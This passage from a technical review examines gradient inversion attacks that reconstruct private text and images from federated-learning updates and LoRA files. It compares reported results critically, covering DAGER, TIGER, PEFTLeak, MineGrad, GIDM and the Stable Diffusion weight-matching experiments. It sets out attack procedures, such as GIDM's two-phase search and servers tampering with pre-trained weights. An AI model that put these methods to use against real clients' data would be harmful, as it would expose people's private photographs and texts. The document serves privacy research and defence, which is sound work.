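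Li and Li's version of DAGER scores 68.2 on eight reviews with GPT-2, which raises doubts about how long their texts were. Eight reviews of only 100 tokens each would total 800 tokens, more than GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and Petrov and colleagues recovered little or nothing beyond that point. The examples Li and Li print are only a sentence or two long. If the texts in the experiments were similar, the batch of 128 contained much less text than the 512-token limit suggests.

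In *TIGER*, published in June 2026, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues point out that a fixed threshold fails when rounding or added noise makes the gradients inexact and pushes the correct tokens slightly out of the span. They return to adjusting random embeddings, but with a new objective. For each position, the attack minimises the distance between the model's internal vectors and the spans of the first 15 layers, then picks the closest token in the vocabulary. Because it computes no dummy gradient, it avoids the second derivatives that make ordinary gradient matching computationally demanding. A single layer's span gives a weak signal under noise, but 15 of them together can still identify the token.

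The attacker has to know the number of texts and their lengths. For each token, the attack tries 500 starting points drawn from the typical embeddings at that position in Wikipedia articles. Kalikman and colleagues tested it on Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, using 16-token passages and adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the gradients. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores.

| Passages in the batch | DAGER, no noise | TIGER, no noise | TIGER, σ = 0.00001 | TIGER, σ = 0.001 |
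|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 71.1 |
| 4 | 90.6 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 85.8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 19.4 |

DAGER scored zero whenever noise was added. It also scored zero when Kalikman and colleagues stored the gradients in a 16-bit format, while TIGER still reached 94.5 with four passages. These zeros probably overstate DAGER's weakness. Petrov and colleagues had adapted it to noise by averaging the distances over several layers, and got a ROUGE-1 of 74.0 on single sentences at the lower noise level, though with GPT-2. They also report scores above 99 for a LLaMA model at 16-bit precision, so the result may depend on where the rounding happens.

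TIGER makes a bigger difference for encoders. Kalikman and colleagues attacked EmbeddingGemma, an encoder with 300 million weights, and adjusted all the tokens in a batch together. With 16 passages of 16 tokens, TIGER reached a ROUGE-1 of 60.3, compared with 23.3 for LAMP. With longer passages, it often recovered the right words in the wrong order. Like DAGER, it loses its signal as the number of tokens approaches the embedding dimension.

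### Why LoRA weakens the span test

With LoRA of rank r, the layer's input goes through the matrix A, whose gradient has only r rows. Each row is a weighted sum of the token embeddings, so the rows span at most r dimensions. This span is too small to contain the embeddings of more than r tokens, so the span test requires a batch of at most r tokens, however long the embeddings are.

With LoRA, too many tokens make even the correct words fail, whereas with a full matrix, too many tokens fill the whole space and every word in the vocabulary passes. In the example with "rain" and "stops", a LoRA of rank 1 might give the attacker only the vector (1, 3, 5), and neither word lies on the line through that vector.

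Petrov and colleagues tested LoRA on LLaMA-3.1 8B with batches of four film-review sentences and got a ROUGE-1 of 94.8. They first trained the model for three epochs, because A receives little usable gradient while B is close to zero. They used rank 256, which they consider standard for LLaMA-2. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) object that typical ranks lie between 1 and 64. At rank 16, the test would fail on anything longer than a short sentence, although a malicious server can get around this limit.

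These results apply to a server that receives the gradient of one small batch. A published LoRA file combines many fine-tuning steps on an entire dataset, in which the number of tokens nearly always far exceeds the rank. Someone who downloads the file without having the initial A also cannot compute how A changed during training.

### Why the test does not carry over to images

The span test needs a finite list of candidates, and even LLaMA-3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is short enough to check one by one. Vision transformers treat image patches much as language models treat tokens, and the gradient's span also contains the patches' embeddings. But a colour patch of 16 × 16 pixels has 768 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible patches has 1,850 digits. Sami and colleagues point out that DAGER cannot search through images because they have no predefined vocabulary. The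 span alone also does not identify the true patches, since any weighted sum of them lies in it too.

*SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) recovers batches of up to about 25 ImageNet pictures exactly. It rules out wrong candidates in another way, using the zeros that ReLU leaves in the gradient. However, it works on fully connected networks, which hardly anyone uses for photographs.

Language models also make the test easier because their training loss involves no random noise. Unless the client uses dropout, the first layer receives embeddings that the attacker can look up. With a diffusion model, even an attacker with a short list of candidate photographs would also have to find the timestep and the noise to test them this way.

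## Recovering images from LoRA updates of an image classifier

LoRA makes images harder to recover too. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) studied this on image classifiers, where an attacker doesn't face the random timestep and noise of a diffusion model. Three existing attacks recovered little from an ordinary LoRA gradient, but one recovered small pictures well when the clients also trained some weights that LoRA normally leaves frozen.

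### Fewer numbers to match

The attack targeted ViT-Small, a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. The network's full gradient has about 21 million values. With LoRA, the client sends about 3.5 million values at rank 128, the highest rank in the study, and about 440,000 at rank 16, the lowest.

Even the smallest of these gradients has far more values than a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072. But many gradient values rise and fall together. Badiya and colleagues estimated the number of independent directions in which the gradient varies from one image to the next, and found fewer with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. With fewer directions, different images can more easily produce nearly the same gradient. Searches that start from different noise then end at different images, all with gradients that match the target.

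### Patches in the wrong place

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers. It then adds a positional embedding specific to the patch's position in the picture. LoRA normally freezes the positional embeddings, so the client's update contains no gradient for them.

The gradient of a LoRA matrix is a sum over all patches, so without positional embeddings an attacker could shuffle the patches without changing the gradient. Frozen positional embeddings make the gradient depend on patch order, but sometimes only slightly.

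Take a picture with two patches, whose embeddings are (5, 1) and (2, 4). The positional embeddings are (0.1, 0) on the left and (0, 0.1) on the right. They feed into a layer with one output, and the derivative of the loss with respect to that output is 1 for the first patch and 2 for the second. The gradient of the layer's weights is

1 · (5.1, 1) + 2 · (2, 4.1) = (9.1, 9.2).

If the attacker's dummy input has the two patches the wrong way round, and each patch keeps its derivative, the gradient is

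2 · (2.1, 4) + 1 · (5, 1.1) = (9.2, 9.1).

The cosine distance between the two is about 0.00006, so swapping the patches back would barely improve the match. In a real network, the derivatives would also change a little, because the positional embeddings affect how the patches interact.

APRIL, a 2022 paper on attacking vision transformers, had already described such copies of the true image with the patches rearranged. Badiya and colleagues found them with LoRA at rank 128, and the arrangement of the patches depended on the starting point. GIAS, which searches with an image generator, also returned jumbled images.

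### What trainable positional embeddings reveal

If clients train the positional embeddings, they also send their gradients. Each embedding acts at only one position, so its gradient is not a sum over the whole picture. In the example, if the layer's weights are w, the gradient is w for the left position and 2w for the right one. The swapped picture gives 2w and w. The cosine distance between the two pictures' gradients is 0.2, more than 3,000 times as large as before.

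Badiya and colleagues gave every layer of ViT-Small its own trainable positional embeddings, which added 0.016% to the computation. The attack matches the gradients of these embeddings, the LoRA matrices and the final classification layer. In the main tests, the client took one step on one image and the attacker knew the label. The table gives the mean PSNR in decibels.

| Attack and dataset | Frozen positional embeddings | Trainable positional embeddings |
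|---|---|---|
| APRIL, CIFAR-10 | 12.75 | 12.03 |
| GradViT, CIFAR-10 | 15.03 | 16.62 |
| GIAS, CIFAR-10 | 15.77 | 25.91 |
| GIAS, CelebA faces (128 × 128) | 11.71 | 19.54 |
| GIAS, Stanford Cars (64 × 64) | 9.04 | 20.78 |

With GIAS on CIFAR-10, the error of a typical pixel falls from 16% of the full range to 5%. On the faces, it falls from 26% to about 10%. Badiya and colleagues say the reconstructions show the right person and the right car, but they judged this by eye rather than with a face recogniser.

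The positional gradients did little for APRIL and GradViT, which have no generator, so it is unclear how much the generator contributed by itself. The face generator was trained on CelebA-HQ, a cleaned-up selection of 30,000 CelebA pictures. Badiya and colleagues state that the generator's training data and the private data do not overlap, but the training data may still include other photographs of the same celebrities.

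Two tests with less suitable generators are more convincing. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 raised the score on CIFAR-100 images from 13.90 to 24.16 decibels when the positional gradients were available. On FEMNIST's handwritten characters, a generator also trained on small colour photographs raised the score from 11.31 to 22.11 decibels. That generator was not trained on handwriting, so most of the recovered detail must come from the gradient. GIAS can recover images unlike the generator's training data because it also adjusts the generator's weights.

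### Rank, starting weights and longer training

Lowering the rank did not remove the leak. The positional gradients improved GIAS by 10.67 decibels at rank 16 and by 10.14 decibels at rank 128. This may be because a lower rank shrinks only the LoRA matrices. With 64 patches per picture, the positional embeddings of all 12 layers hold about 300,000 numbers at any rank.

The quality of the recovered images depended on the starting values of the LoRA matrices. For their main results, Badiya and colleagues started B at random values instead of at zero, so that A received a gradient from the first step. With B started at zero, as is standard, GIAS scored 13.48 decibels with frozen positional embeddings and 23.47 with trainable ones, both about two decibels lower than with random values. With LoRA-One, which derives the starting matrices from a gradient of the full weights, it scored 10.32 decibels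 in both settings. Badiya and colleagues do not explain why the positional gradients did not help with LoRA-One.

Trainable positional embeddings helped less when ViT-Small had been pre-trained on CIFAR images instead of ImageNet, raising the score only from 15.08 to 17.67 decibels.

Larger batches protected the images better than lower ranks did. With trainable positional embeddings, GIAS reached 20.97 decibels on batches of four CIFAR-10 images, but only 13.71 on batches of 16 and 11.83 on batches of 32. Results for the faces followed the same pattern.

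Local training also removed most of the advantage. Badiya and colleagues gave each client 16 images and let it take between two and eight steps. The positional gradients then raised GIAS from about 11 decibels to between 13.1 and 13.6. GradViT reached about 14 decibels with frozen positional embeddings and gained nothing from trainable ones. The abstract's claim that the gains persist under federated averaging therefore holds only for GIAS, where the gain shrinks from ten decibels to between two and three, and the resulting pictures are poor.

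None of these tests used full-size photographs. Guo and colleagues also attacked vision transformers fine-tuned with LoRA, and got relatively good reconstructions of small images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA but poor ones of larger ImageNet images. Low-rank updates therefore do not reliably protect small images, but there is little evidence that an honest-but-curious server can recover large ones.

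### Whether such a server is still honest-but-curious

Badiya and colleagues call their server honest-but-curious. They point out that the server always chooses the architecture in federated learning. Their server announces the extra embeddings, leaves the clients' training procedure alone and sends no hidden malicious weights. They also argue that a malicious server would hand out a model that performs badly, whereas their modified model performs at least as well as the original. Its accuracy was 97.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.7% for the original, and 85.0% on Stanford Cars, compared with 84.4%.

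This does not meet the definition of Geiping and colleagues, which rules out any change the server makes to the architecture to suit its attack, even if the model still works well. Badiya and colleagues write that the server introduces the embeddings intentionally, and in their attack it does so to obtain the positional gradients. The gains in accuracy are also too small to explain the choice. On CIFAR-10 the difference is no larger than the standard deviation between runs, and on Stanford Cars it is only slightly larger.

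However, a server could choose the same architecture for innocent reasons, since other researchers had already proposed positional embeddings in every layer to improve vision transformers. It would still receive the revealing gradients and could decide to exploit them later. Clients could inspect the model and find nothing suspicious.

The table's scores with frozen positional embeddings, between 12.75 and 15.77 decibels on CIFAR-10, are the better guide to what an honest-but-curious server learns from ordinary LoRA training, though the GIAS scores slightly overstate the leakage because of the random starting matrices. The 25.91-decibel score shows how much training the positional embeddings, a plausible design choice, can add.

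### Servers that tamper with the pre-trained model

In two other attacks, the server is clearly malicious. It alters the weights of the pre-trained model before the clients download it, and sets the small trainable modules to values that suit the attack. The altered model carries the private data almost unchanged to these modules, so their gradients contain close copies of it. The server can then calculate the data directly, without a search.

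*Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Sami, Sen and colleagues, 2025) presents PEFTLeak, an attack on adapters. Like LoRA, adapters are small trainable additions to a frozen model, but they are separate layers placed between the existing ones. For the attack to work, the server must see each client's update individually and have a public dataset to estimate some statistics of typical image patches.

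PEFTLeak recovers images patch by patch. It recovered 110 of the 128 patches from a batch of 32 CIFAR-100 images, and up to 72.6% of the patches from a batch of 128. With ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels, it recovered 90% of the patches from a batch of eight and 62.6% from a batch of 64. When Valadi and colleagues simulated an honest-but-curious server with images of this size, four of their five modern classifiers leaked at most weak traces of colour, even when the server had the full gradient for a single image.

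Narrower adapters leak less in each round, but the server can target different patches in the next round. With adapters of width 8 instead of 64, the attack recovered a single patch of one example image in the first round and the whole image after five rounds.

In *MineGrad*, Sami and colleagues extend this kind of attack to LoRA. Their attack needs no public dataset and, unlike the span test on text, still works when the number of tokens exceeds the rank. A low rank limits what the server can learn from one layer, so the attack combines information from several. At rank 4, it recovered CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images that were close to the originals but not exact, with average LPIPS scores of 0.20 and 0.21, respectively. The paper reports no results for full-size photographs.

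The same attack works on text. At rank 4, it recovered 16-token passages perfectly or almost perfectly from most of the language models tested. With 64 passages in a batch, it recovered between 42% and 52% of the tokens, depending on the dataset. Clients that used the Adam optimiser were no safer, because the first Adam step preserves the signs of the gradient, which were enough to identify the tokens.

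### Whether clients would notice

Researchers disagree about how likely clients are to detect such a server. Guo and colleagues think detection is easy and advise clients to check the architecture and weights of every model they receive. Kalikman and colleagues say only that clients may detect the server if they can audit the model or the protocol. Geiping and colleagues had already noted that users, or a provider they trust, would have to vet incoming models.

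Sami and colleagues doubt that this happens in practice. People often download pre-trained models without formal verification, and federated training typically runs in the background, such as while a phone charges overnight. MineGrad is not designed to keep the model accurate, so a client that monitored its training loss might become suspicious. But the attack needs only one round, and if the server attacks early in training, when accuracy is low anyway, it will already have the data by the time anyone notices.

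Both positions can be right, since they concern different clients. A hospital that tests each new model on a few labelled scans before training would probably find that a tampered one is useless. A phone that trains automatically runs no such test unless its software includes one. If the server claims to use a well-known public model, the phone's software could compare the weights with the published file. That comparison is impossible if the server pre-trained the model itself, which both attacks allow for.

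Badiya and colleagues argue that tampering also fails over longer training. When they simulated a complete run of federated averaging, PEFTLeak recovered nothing and the model's accuracy fell to zero. They attribute this to clients changing the weights the attack relies on. However, PEFTLeak's server can replace the adapters in every round, so the result may depend on whether the simulation allowed this.

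For a single training step on CIFAR-10, the better attack depends on the batch size. With one image, GIAS with positional gradients reached a PSNR of 25.91 decibels, against 16.25 for PEFTLeak. With batches of 32, PEFTLeak had the higher PSNR, at 14.36 decibels against 11.83, and the higher SSIM, at 0.585 against 0.110. Badiya and colleagues call PEFTLeak's lead at large batch sizes marginal, which fits the PSNR but not the SSIM. A server that tampers with the weights can recover much of the images' structure from batches on which gradient matching fails.

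## Recovering images from the gradients of a diffusion model

The image attacks described so far all targeted classifiers or object detectors. Huang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Inversion of Federated Diffusion Models*, were the first to use gradient matching against a diffusion model. (This is Jiyue Huang's group in Delft, not the group that studied batch normalisation in 2021.) They recovered 128 × 128-pixel faces almost exactly when the attacker knew the noise and the timestep. Their revised version, *GIDM* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), reports similar success for an attacker who knows neither, but gives no exact scores.

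In federated learning, parties that are not allowed to share their images, such as hospitals, can train a diffusion model together. In each round, a client picks an image, samples a timestep and noise, and sends the gradient of the denoising loss to an honest-but-curious server. *Personalized Federated Training of Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) cites two earlier systems that train a shared diffusion model from client gradients and warns that this protocol does not guarantee privacy by itself.

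### The unknown noise and timestep

For an image x, noise ε and timestep t, the client computes

g = ∇_θ ‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε, t)‖².

The noise appears twice in this formula, as part of the noisy image that the network receives and as the target it should predict, much like a classifier's label. But the attacker can't read the noise off the last layer's gradient like a label, because the noise has as many values as the image and the last layer is usually convolutional. That layer's bias gradient contains only one sum of prediction errors for each colour channel.

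We can use a model with one weight, w, to see what happens when the attacker guesses the noise wrong. The model predicts the noise by multiplying the noisy input by w. Let w = 0, and let the noisy input be 0.8x + 0.6e, where x is the private input and e is the noise the client draws. These coefficients correspond to a timestep of roughly 200 in Ho and colleagues' schedule. Let x = 1 and e = 0.5.

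1. The noisy input is 0.8 · 1 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 1.1.
2. The model predicts 0, so the loss is (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25.
3. The gradient with respect to w is −2 · 0.5 · 1.1 = −1.1.

An attacker who knows e solves −2 · 0.5 · (0.8x + 0.3) = −1.1 and gets x = 1. An attacker who guesses e = 1 solves −2 · 1 · (0.8x + 0.6) = −1.1 and gets x ≈ −0.06. This wrong answer also reproduces the gradient exactly, so the attacker can't detect the error by checking that the distance is zero. Every nonzero guess for e gives some x that fits.

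More weights can remove this ambiguity. Suppose the model also adds a bias, which is currently 0. The gradient for the bias is −2 · 0.5 = −1, so the attacker can compute e = 0.5, then the noisy input 1.1, and then x = 1. But computing x still requires the timestep. If the attacker wrongly assumes the mixture 0.6x + 0.8e, which belongs to a timestep of roughly 300, they get x = 1.17. A real network also receives the timestep as an input, so a wrong timestep will usually change the dummy gradient in ways the attacker can detect.

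A 128 × 128 colour image has 49,152 values, and its noise has another 49,152. Diffusion models commonly have tens of millions of weights, so the gradient still contains far more values than the attacker has to find, though this does not guarantee success.

High timesteps make the task harder. If the attacker knows the noisy picture exactly but estimates the noise with an error δ, the error in the recovered picture is

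δ · √(1 − ᾱₜ) / √ᾱₜ.

In the example, this is 0.75δ. With Ho and colleagues' schedule, it is about 3.4δ at timestep 500 and about 160δ at timestep 1,000. Clients draw all timesteps equally often, so about half of all gradients would magnify an error in the noise more than threefold. Huang and colleagues do not report their results by timestep.

### Searching through the trained model

The attack, called GIDM, has two phases. In the first, the attacker, which is the server, uses the finished diffusion model to keep the dummy input realistic. The server has this model at the end of training, so it doesn't need an outside image generator like those in earlier attacks on classifiers. But it must store a client's gradient and the weights from that round until then.

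1. Draw random noise of the same size as the picture.
2. Run the finished diffusion model on this noise to turn it into a picture.
3. Compute the gradient that this picture would have produced with the stored weights.
4. Measure its distance to the client's gradient, and change the starting noise to reduce it.
5. After several thousand repetitions, stop using the finished model and adjust the pixels of the picture directly.

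The attacker generates the starting noise in step 1 independently of the noise that the client added to the private image.

In the published example, the first phase takes 5,000 iterations and the second takes 1,500. The first picture shows an arbitrary face. Its colours soon approach those of the private photograph, but outlines such as the hair take much longer. After about 3,000 iterations, the face begins to resemble the one in the photograph, but it is still not an exact match after 10,000.

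The second phase supplies the missing details. It also takes far less computation per iteration, because each iteration of the first phase generates a picture, which requires 1,000 denoising steps with the standard method. The first phase's 5,000 iterations would therefore take five million forward passes through the network, plus the backward passes. Huang and colleagues ran the attack on a single consumer graphics card but do not report how long it took.

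They compare gradients by Euclidean distance instead of the cosine distance used in the 2020 attack. The cosine distance was large in their model, and they thought it might make the search unstable. So matching only the gradient's direction, which worked well for ResNets, may not suit diffusion models.

### Estimating the noise and the timestep

Huang and colleagues try to recover the noise and timestep along with the image, as Scheliga and colleagues did with dropout masks. They use one Adam optimiser each for the dummy image, noise and timestep, and all three reduce the same gradient distance.

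Real training noise follows a normal distribution, and large changes could turn the dummy noise into something that a client would almost never draw. The attack therefore updates only the picture and the timestep for 50 iterations, then updates the noise as well for the next 50, and keeps alternating.

The timestep is a whole number, so the optimiser cannot change it gradually. The attack gives each of the 1,000 possible timesteps a score, adjusts the scores, and uses the timestep with the highest score. However, a small change in the scores usually leaves the same timestep with the highest score, so the gradient distance stays the same and gives the optimiser no useful direction for adjusting them. Neither version of the paper explains how the attack solves this problem. An attacker could also try the timesteps one by one, at up to 1,000 times the computation, but could not try every possible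 noise sample.

Huang and colleagues repeated the joint search for one face with parts of it disabled. When they left the timestep at a random value, the result was close to random pixels. When they optimised the timestep but left the noise at random values, they recovered what was clearly a face in roughly the right colours, but without the original's details. They conclude that the timestep matters more and compare it to a classifier's label, because it determines which denoising task the network was being trained on.

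*CGI-DM* (2024) is a method for detecting copyrighted pictures in a model's training data. It needs part of the picture to start with, and it searches for a completion that the fine-tuned model denoises better than the base model does, rather than one that matches an update. It averages over many random draws of noise and timestep, so it doesn't need the ones used in training.

### Results when the attacker knows the noise and timestep

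In the main experiments of the 2024 version, the server draws the noise and the timestep and sends them to the clients. The attacker therefore knows both and only has to recover the image. Huang and colleagues tested this on 128 × 128 pixel images of CelebA faces and of bedrooms.

For comparison, they adapted two attacks on classifiers, DLG and the 2020 attack by Geiping and colleagues. Both start from random pixels, use Adam, and receive the client's true noise and timestep. DLG still compares gradients by Euclidean distance, and the 2020 attack still uses cosine distance.

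The PSNR values in the paper are about 48 decibels too high to compare with other work. They are consistent with measuring errors on a scale from 0 to 1 but using 255 as the maximum pixel value, which adds 20 · log₁₀ 255 = 48.1 decibels. The table subtracts this amount, so the 79.49 decibels reported for GIDM on faces become 31.4.

| Attack | PSNR, faces | SSIM, faces | LPIPS, faces | SSIM, bedrooms | LPIPS, bedrooms |
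|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted 2020 attack | 14.3 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Adapted DLG | 18.0 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| GIDM, first phase only | 22.2 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| GIDM, both phases | 31.4 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.003 |

With both phases, a typical pixel of a face is off by less than 3% of the full range, and Huang and colleagues describe the pictures as nearly indistinguishable from the originals. The first phase alone gets the main colours, outlines and positions right but changes details such as the shape of the face or the hair, so an attacker who stopped there might end up with a convincing picture of a different person. In the bedroom images, the first phase alone also changes whole objects, such as doors.

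Both adapted attacks failed even though they had the true noise and timestep. They produced pictures with roughly the right colours, but the faces and bedrooms were missing. The random draws therefore cannot be the only reason diffusion models are hard to attack.

A likely reason is that random pixels are too far from the right picture for the search to find it. The second phase of GIDM works in essentially the same way as the adapted DLG, using Adam to change pixels and reduce the Euclidean distance between the gradients. The main difference is the starting picture. On faces, the search reaches an SSIM of 0.39 when it starts from noise and 0.91 when it starts from the result of the first phase. The gradient therefore contains enough information to correct a good guess in great detail.

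It is less clear that the comparison was fair to the 2020 attack. Huang and colleagues mention its cosine distance but not its smoothness penalty, its use of gradient signs, or its restarts. They used a constant learning rate of 0.01, while the original attack lowers its step size three times. In their experiments, Euclidean distance did better than cosine distance, the reverse of the result on a trained ResNet. A carefully tuned version of the attack might score higher. Huang (2026) acknowledges that further adapted attacks would be useful for comparison in *Detecting Vulnerabilities of Heterogeneous Federated Learning Systems*, a dissertation that includes this research.

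### Results when the clients keep them secret

Clients can easily draw the noise and the timestep themselves, as in ordinary diffusion training. Huang and colleagues point out that the model learns equally well whether the client or the server draws them, so clients have no reason to let the server choose. A server that did choose could also favour low timesteps, at which the noisy image is almost identical to the private one.

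The 2024 version adds the joint search in an extended attack, GIDM+, for clients that keep both the noise and the timestep secret. Huang and colleagues tested it only on 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR photographs, where it reached an SSIM of 0.54 and an LPIPS of 0.14. The adapted 2020 attack scored 0.25 and 0.32, and the adapted DLG 0.005 and 0.34. This time the adapted attacks had to use random noise and a random timestep, so their poor results were to be expected.

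The pixel errors from this experiment are hard to interpret. DLG has a mean squared error of 69, which is impossible if all pixels lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting 48.1 decibels from the PSNR of GIDM+ leaves only 4.5 decibels, which is worse than a plain grey square would score. Yet its reconstructions resemble the originals fairly well on the other two measures. The attack probably let pixels leave the permitted range, or the researchers measured errors on a different scale.

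Huang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that GIDM+ struggled with larger images, and attributed this to the large number of unknown noise values. The 2025 version instead reports that GIDM, which now always includes the joint search, recovers 128 × 128 pixel images of faces and bedrooms without knowing the noise or the timestep. The recovered images are again nearly indistinguishable from the originals, and GIDM beats the adapted attacks on all four measures.

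This would be a much more serious threat because it removes the attacker's least realistic advantage. But the 2025 version shows its scores only in bar charts, so all the exact figures for large images come from the easier 2024 setting. Its description of the comparison is also ambiguous. According to one sentence, the adapted attacks received the true noise and timestep, but according to another in the same paragraph, they drew both at random and kept them fixed.

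Huang and colleagues do not explain what made the larger images recoverable. Both versions describe the joint search in almost the same words, including the interval of 50 iterations. Huang's dissertation reprints the 2025 experiments, but its concluding chapter describes the reconstruction as successful for a server that knows the noise and the timestep.

The 2025 version includes two tests in which the attacker knows either the noise or the timestep and has to find the other. When the timestep was unknown, the search took a less direct route but ended at the right face. When the noise was unknown, it passed through some deformed faces and ended at a picture that resembled the original. The tests make it plausible that an attacker can recover large pictures without either value, but each shows a single face, so they do not establish how often this works. Huang and colleagues have published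 their code, so other researchers can check.

### How much comes from the finished model

The finished model gives GIDM an unusual advantage because the clients trained it on the images that the attacker wants to recover. Diffusion models can memorise training images, so if this one has memorised the private photograph, or many others of the same person, the first phase may recover part of the face from the model rather than from the gradient.

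Some of the results suggest that memory is not the whole explanation. The search begins with a face that doesn't resemble the private photograph, and the face becomes more like the photograph as the gradient distance falls. The second phase sharply reduces the remaining error without using the finished model. So the gradient clearly contributes, but the experiments do not measure how much.

A useful further test would be to give the attacker a diffusion model trained on other people's faces, which would show whether GIDM works when its generator wasn't trained on the private images. Another would be to replace the client's gradient with random noise, as Guo and colleagues did with an attack on classifiers, and see how close the finished model gets to the private images by itself.

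The training setup is also unclear. In the algorithm that Huang and colleagues describe, each client sends a gradient from one sampled image per round, and they trained for 50 rounds. A network cannot learn to generate convincing faces in 50 such steps, so a round in the experiments presumably included much more training. But the attack matches a single gradient. A client that took many steps between updates would use new noise and a new timestep for each step, which GIDM cannot handle.

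Huang and colleagues say that the server can attack any round, but they don't say which round they tested, so it is also unclear how far training had progressed when the client computed the attacked gradients. For classifiers, gradients from early rounds leak much more than those from later rounds, and the same could be true for diffusion models.

### Larger diffusion models

GIDM's results apply to small diffusion models that work directly on pixels and take no text prompt. The attacker has the full gradient from a single image. In a batch, each image would have its own noise and timestep, and the attacker would have to separate them from one averaged gradient. The experiments also leave out LoRA, which would give the attacker far fewer gradient values to match.

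Stable Diffusion adds other difficulties. The attacker would have to recover the latent instead of the pixels, and the caption would be another unknown unless the attacker could guess it. However, Stable Diffusion's decoder and base model are public and could help limit the search to realistic images.

Nobody seems to have extended GIDM to latent or transformer-based diffusion models. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety research on diffusion models, lists gradient inversion as one of four main threats to the privacy of their training data. But research on gradient matching mostly uses diffusion models as a tool. The review of such attacks in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) mentions diffusion models only as generators that help the attacker reconstruct other networks' training data. It lists large batches, repeated training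 rounds and language models as the harder settings that researchers have moved on to.

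## Matching the weights of a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on faces

Huang and colleagues' attack on small diffusion models matched a single gradient, but someone who downloads a LoRA file for Stable Diffusion has only the end result of an entire fine-tuning run. Yao tried to match such files, and the attack produced the right person's face about 1% of the time. This was the baseline for Yao's new attack, which uses an encoder instead of matching updates and reached 99%.

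### The fine-tuned models and the attack

Yao fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DreamBooth on 512 × 512-pixel images. Each model learned one face or object from three to six photographs, whose captions used a random string of four to eleven letters as the trigger word. The training set also included 200 class images.

Each run took 1,000 steps with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step (weight decay). Yao clipped the gradients to a maximum length of 1. The 128 LoRA matrices had rank 16, held about 1.6 million numbers in total, and modified both the denoising network and the text encoder. Each run started from new random values.

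The faces came from CelebA-HQ, which has 30,000 pictures of 6,217 people. Yao trained the encoder on pictures of 5,000 of these people and used the others for testing. The objects came from the DreamBooth dataset.

The attack follows the 2020 method for long updates, replaying the fine-tuning on a dummy input that starts as random noise. Because the captions are also secret, the attack searches for their token embeddings, as in the attacks on language models. Yao ran the attack for 100,000 Adam steps, with a learning rate of 0.01 in the main test.

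### Faces of the wrong people

To measure recognition accuracy, Yao trained a face recogniser on the private photographs. The table also shows scores for pictures that the fine-tuned model generated from the trigger word, and for pictures that Yao's encoder produced from only one of the 128 LoRA matrices.

| Source of the picture | CLIP-I | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model with the trigger word | 0.88 | 0.99 |
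| Matching, learning rate 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.015 |
| Matching, learning rate 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.010 |
| Matching, learning rate 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.024 |
| Matching, learning rate 0.0001 | 0.75 | 0.014 |
| Encoder with one LoRA matrix | 0.73 | 0.011 |

Yao calls the output of the one-matrix encoder "completely random". The recogniser still assigned 1.1% of these pictures to the right person, so unrelated faces score about 1%. Matching did no better in the main test. Its score of 2.4% was the best of four attempts, and the scores show no trend with the learning rate, so the matched faces contain no measurable information about identity.

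A CLIP-I of 0.75 is weak evidence of partial success, because CLIP-I is a poor measure of identity here. Yao also tested four weakened versions of the encoder that used all the matrices. Three of them had a CLIP-I between 0.73 and 0.75, about the same as for matching, but their recognition accuracy ranged from 0.23 to 0.65. A CLIP-I in this range probably means little more than that both pictures show a face.

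Yao's third measure, CLIP-T, scores how well a picture matches a text prompt on a scale from 0 to 100, and it differs little between the methods. On faces, matching scored 23.20 and the fine-tuned model with the trigger word scored 25.54. On objects, matching scored 24.86, slightly more than the full encoder's 24.57, even though the encoder was much better at recovering the right object. A clear picture of a dog fits a prompt about a dog fairly well even if it shows the wrong dog.

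The evidence for objects is weaker because Yao had no recogniser for them. Matched pictures had a CLIP-I score of 0.78, compared with 0.95 for pictures generated with the trigger word. On DINO similarity, which compares features from a vision network trained without labels, the scores were 0.68 and 0.88. But when Yao repeated the trigger-word test with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the correct pictures scored only 0.60, so a score of 0.68 does not by itself mean that the object is wrong. However, Yao reports that the matched pictures of a toy duck looked completely different from the private photographs.

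### An attack that assumes training has converged

Yao's second baseline uses only the final weights instead of replaying the training, and assumes that training continued until the weights converged. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of attack for binary classifiers in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*.

They relied on a theorem about certain ReLU networks whose training continues long after they classify every image correctly. The weights of such a network grow, but their direction approaches one that satisfies

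θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

Here Φ is the network's output, yᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the class of image xᵢ, and λᵢ is that image's share in the final weights. Only the images closest to the border between the two classes can have a share above zero. This equation is one of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions.

The final weights are thus a weighted sum of gradients at the training images, all computed at the same, known weights. The attacker searches for images and coefficients that make this sum equal the final weights. This resembles gradient matching, with the weights in place of the observed gradient.

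Haim and colleagues tried it on networks with three fully connected layers that they had trained for a million epochs on 500 small images. They recovered dozens of the training images, slightly noisy but clearly recognisable.

Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, extended the attack to more classes and other losses, including the squared error that diffusion models use. For these losses, they assume training with weight decay, which adds a penalty to the loss ℓ:

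L = Σᵢ ℓ(Φ(θ; xᵢ), yᵢ) + (κ/2) ‖θ‖².

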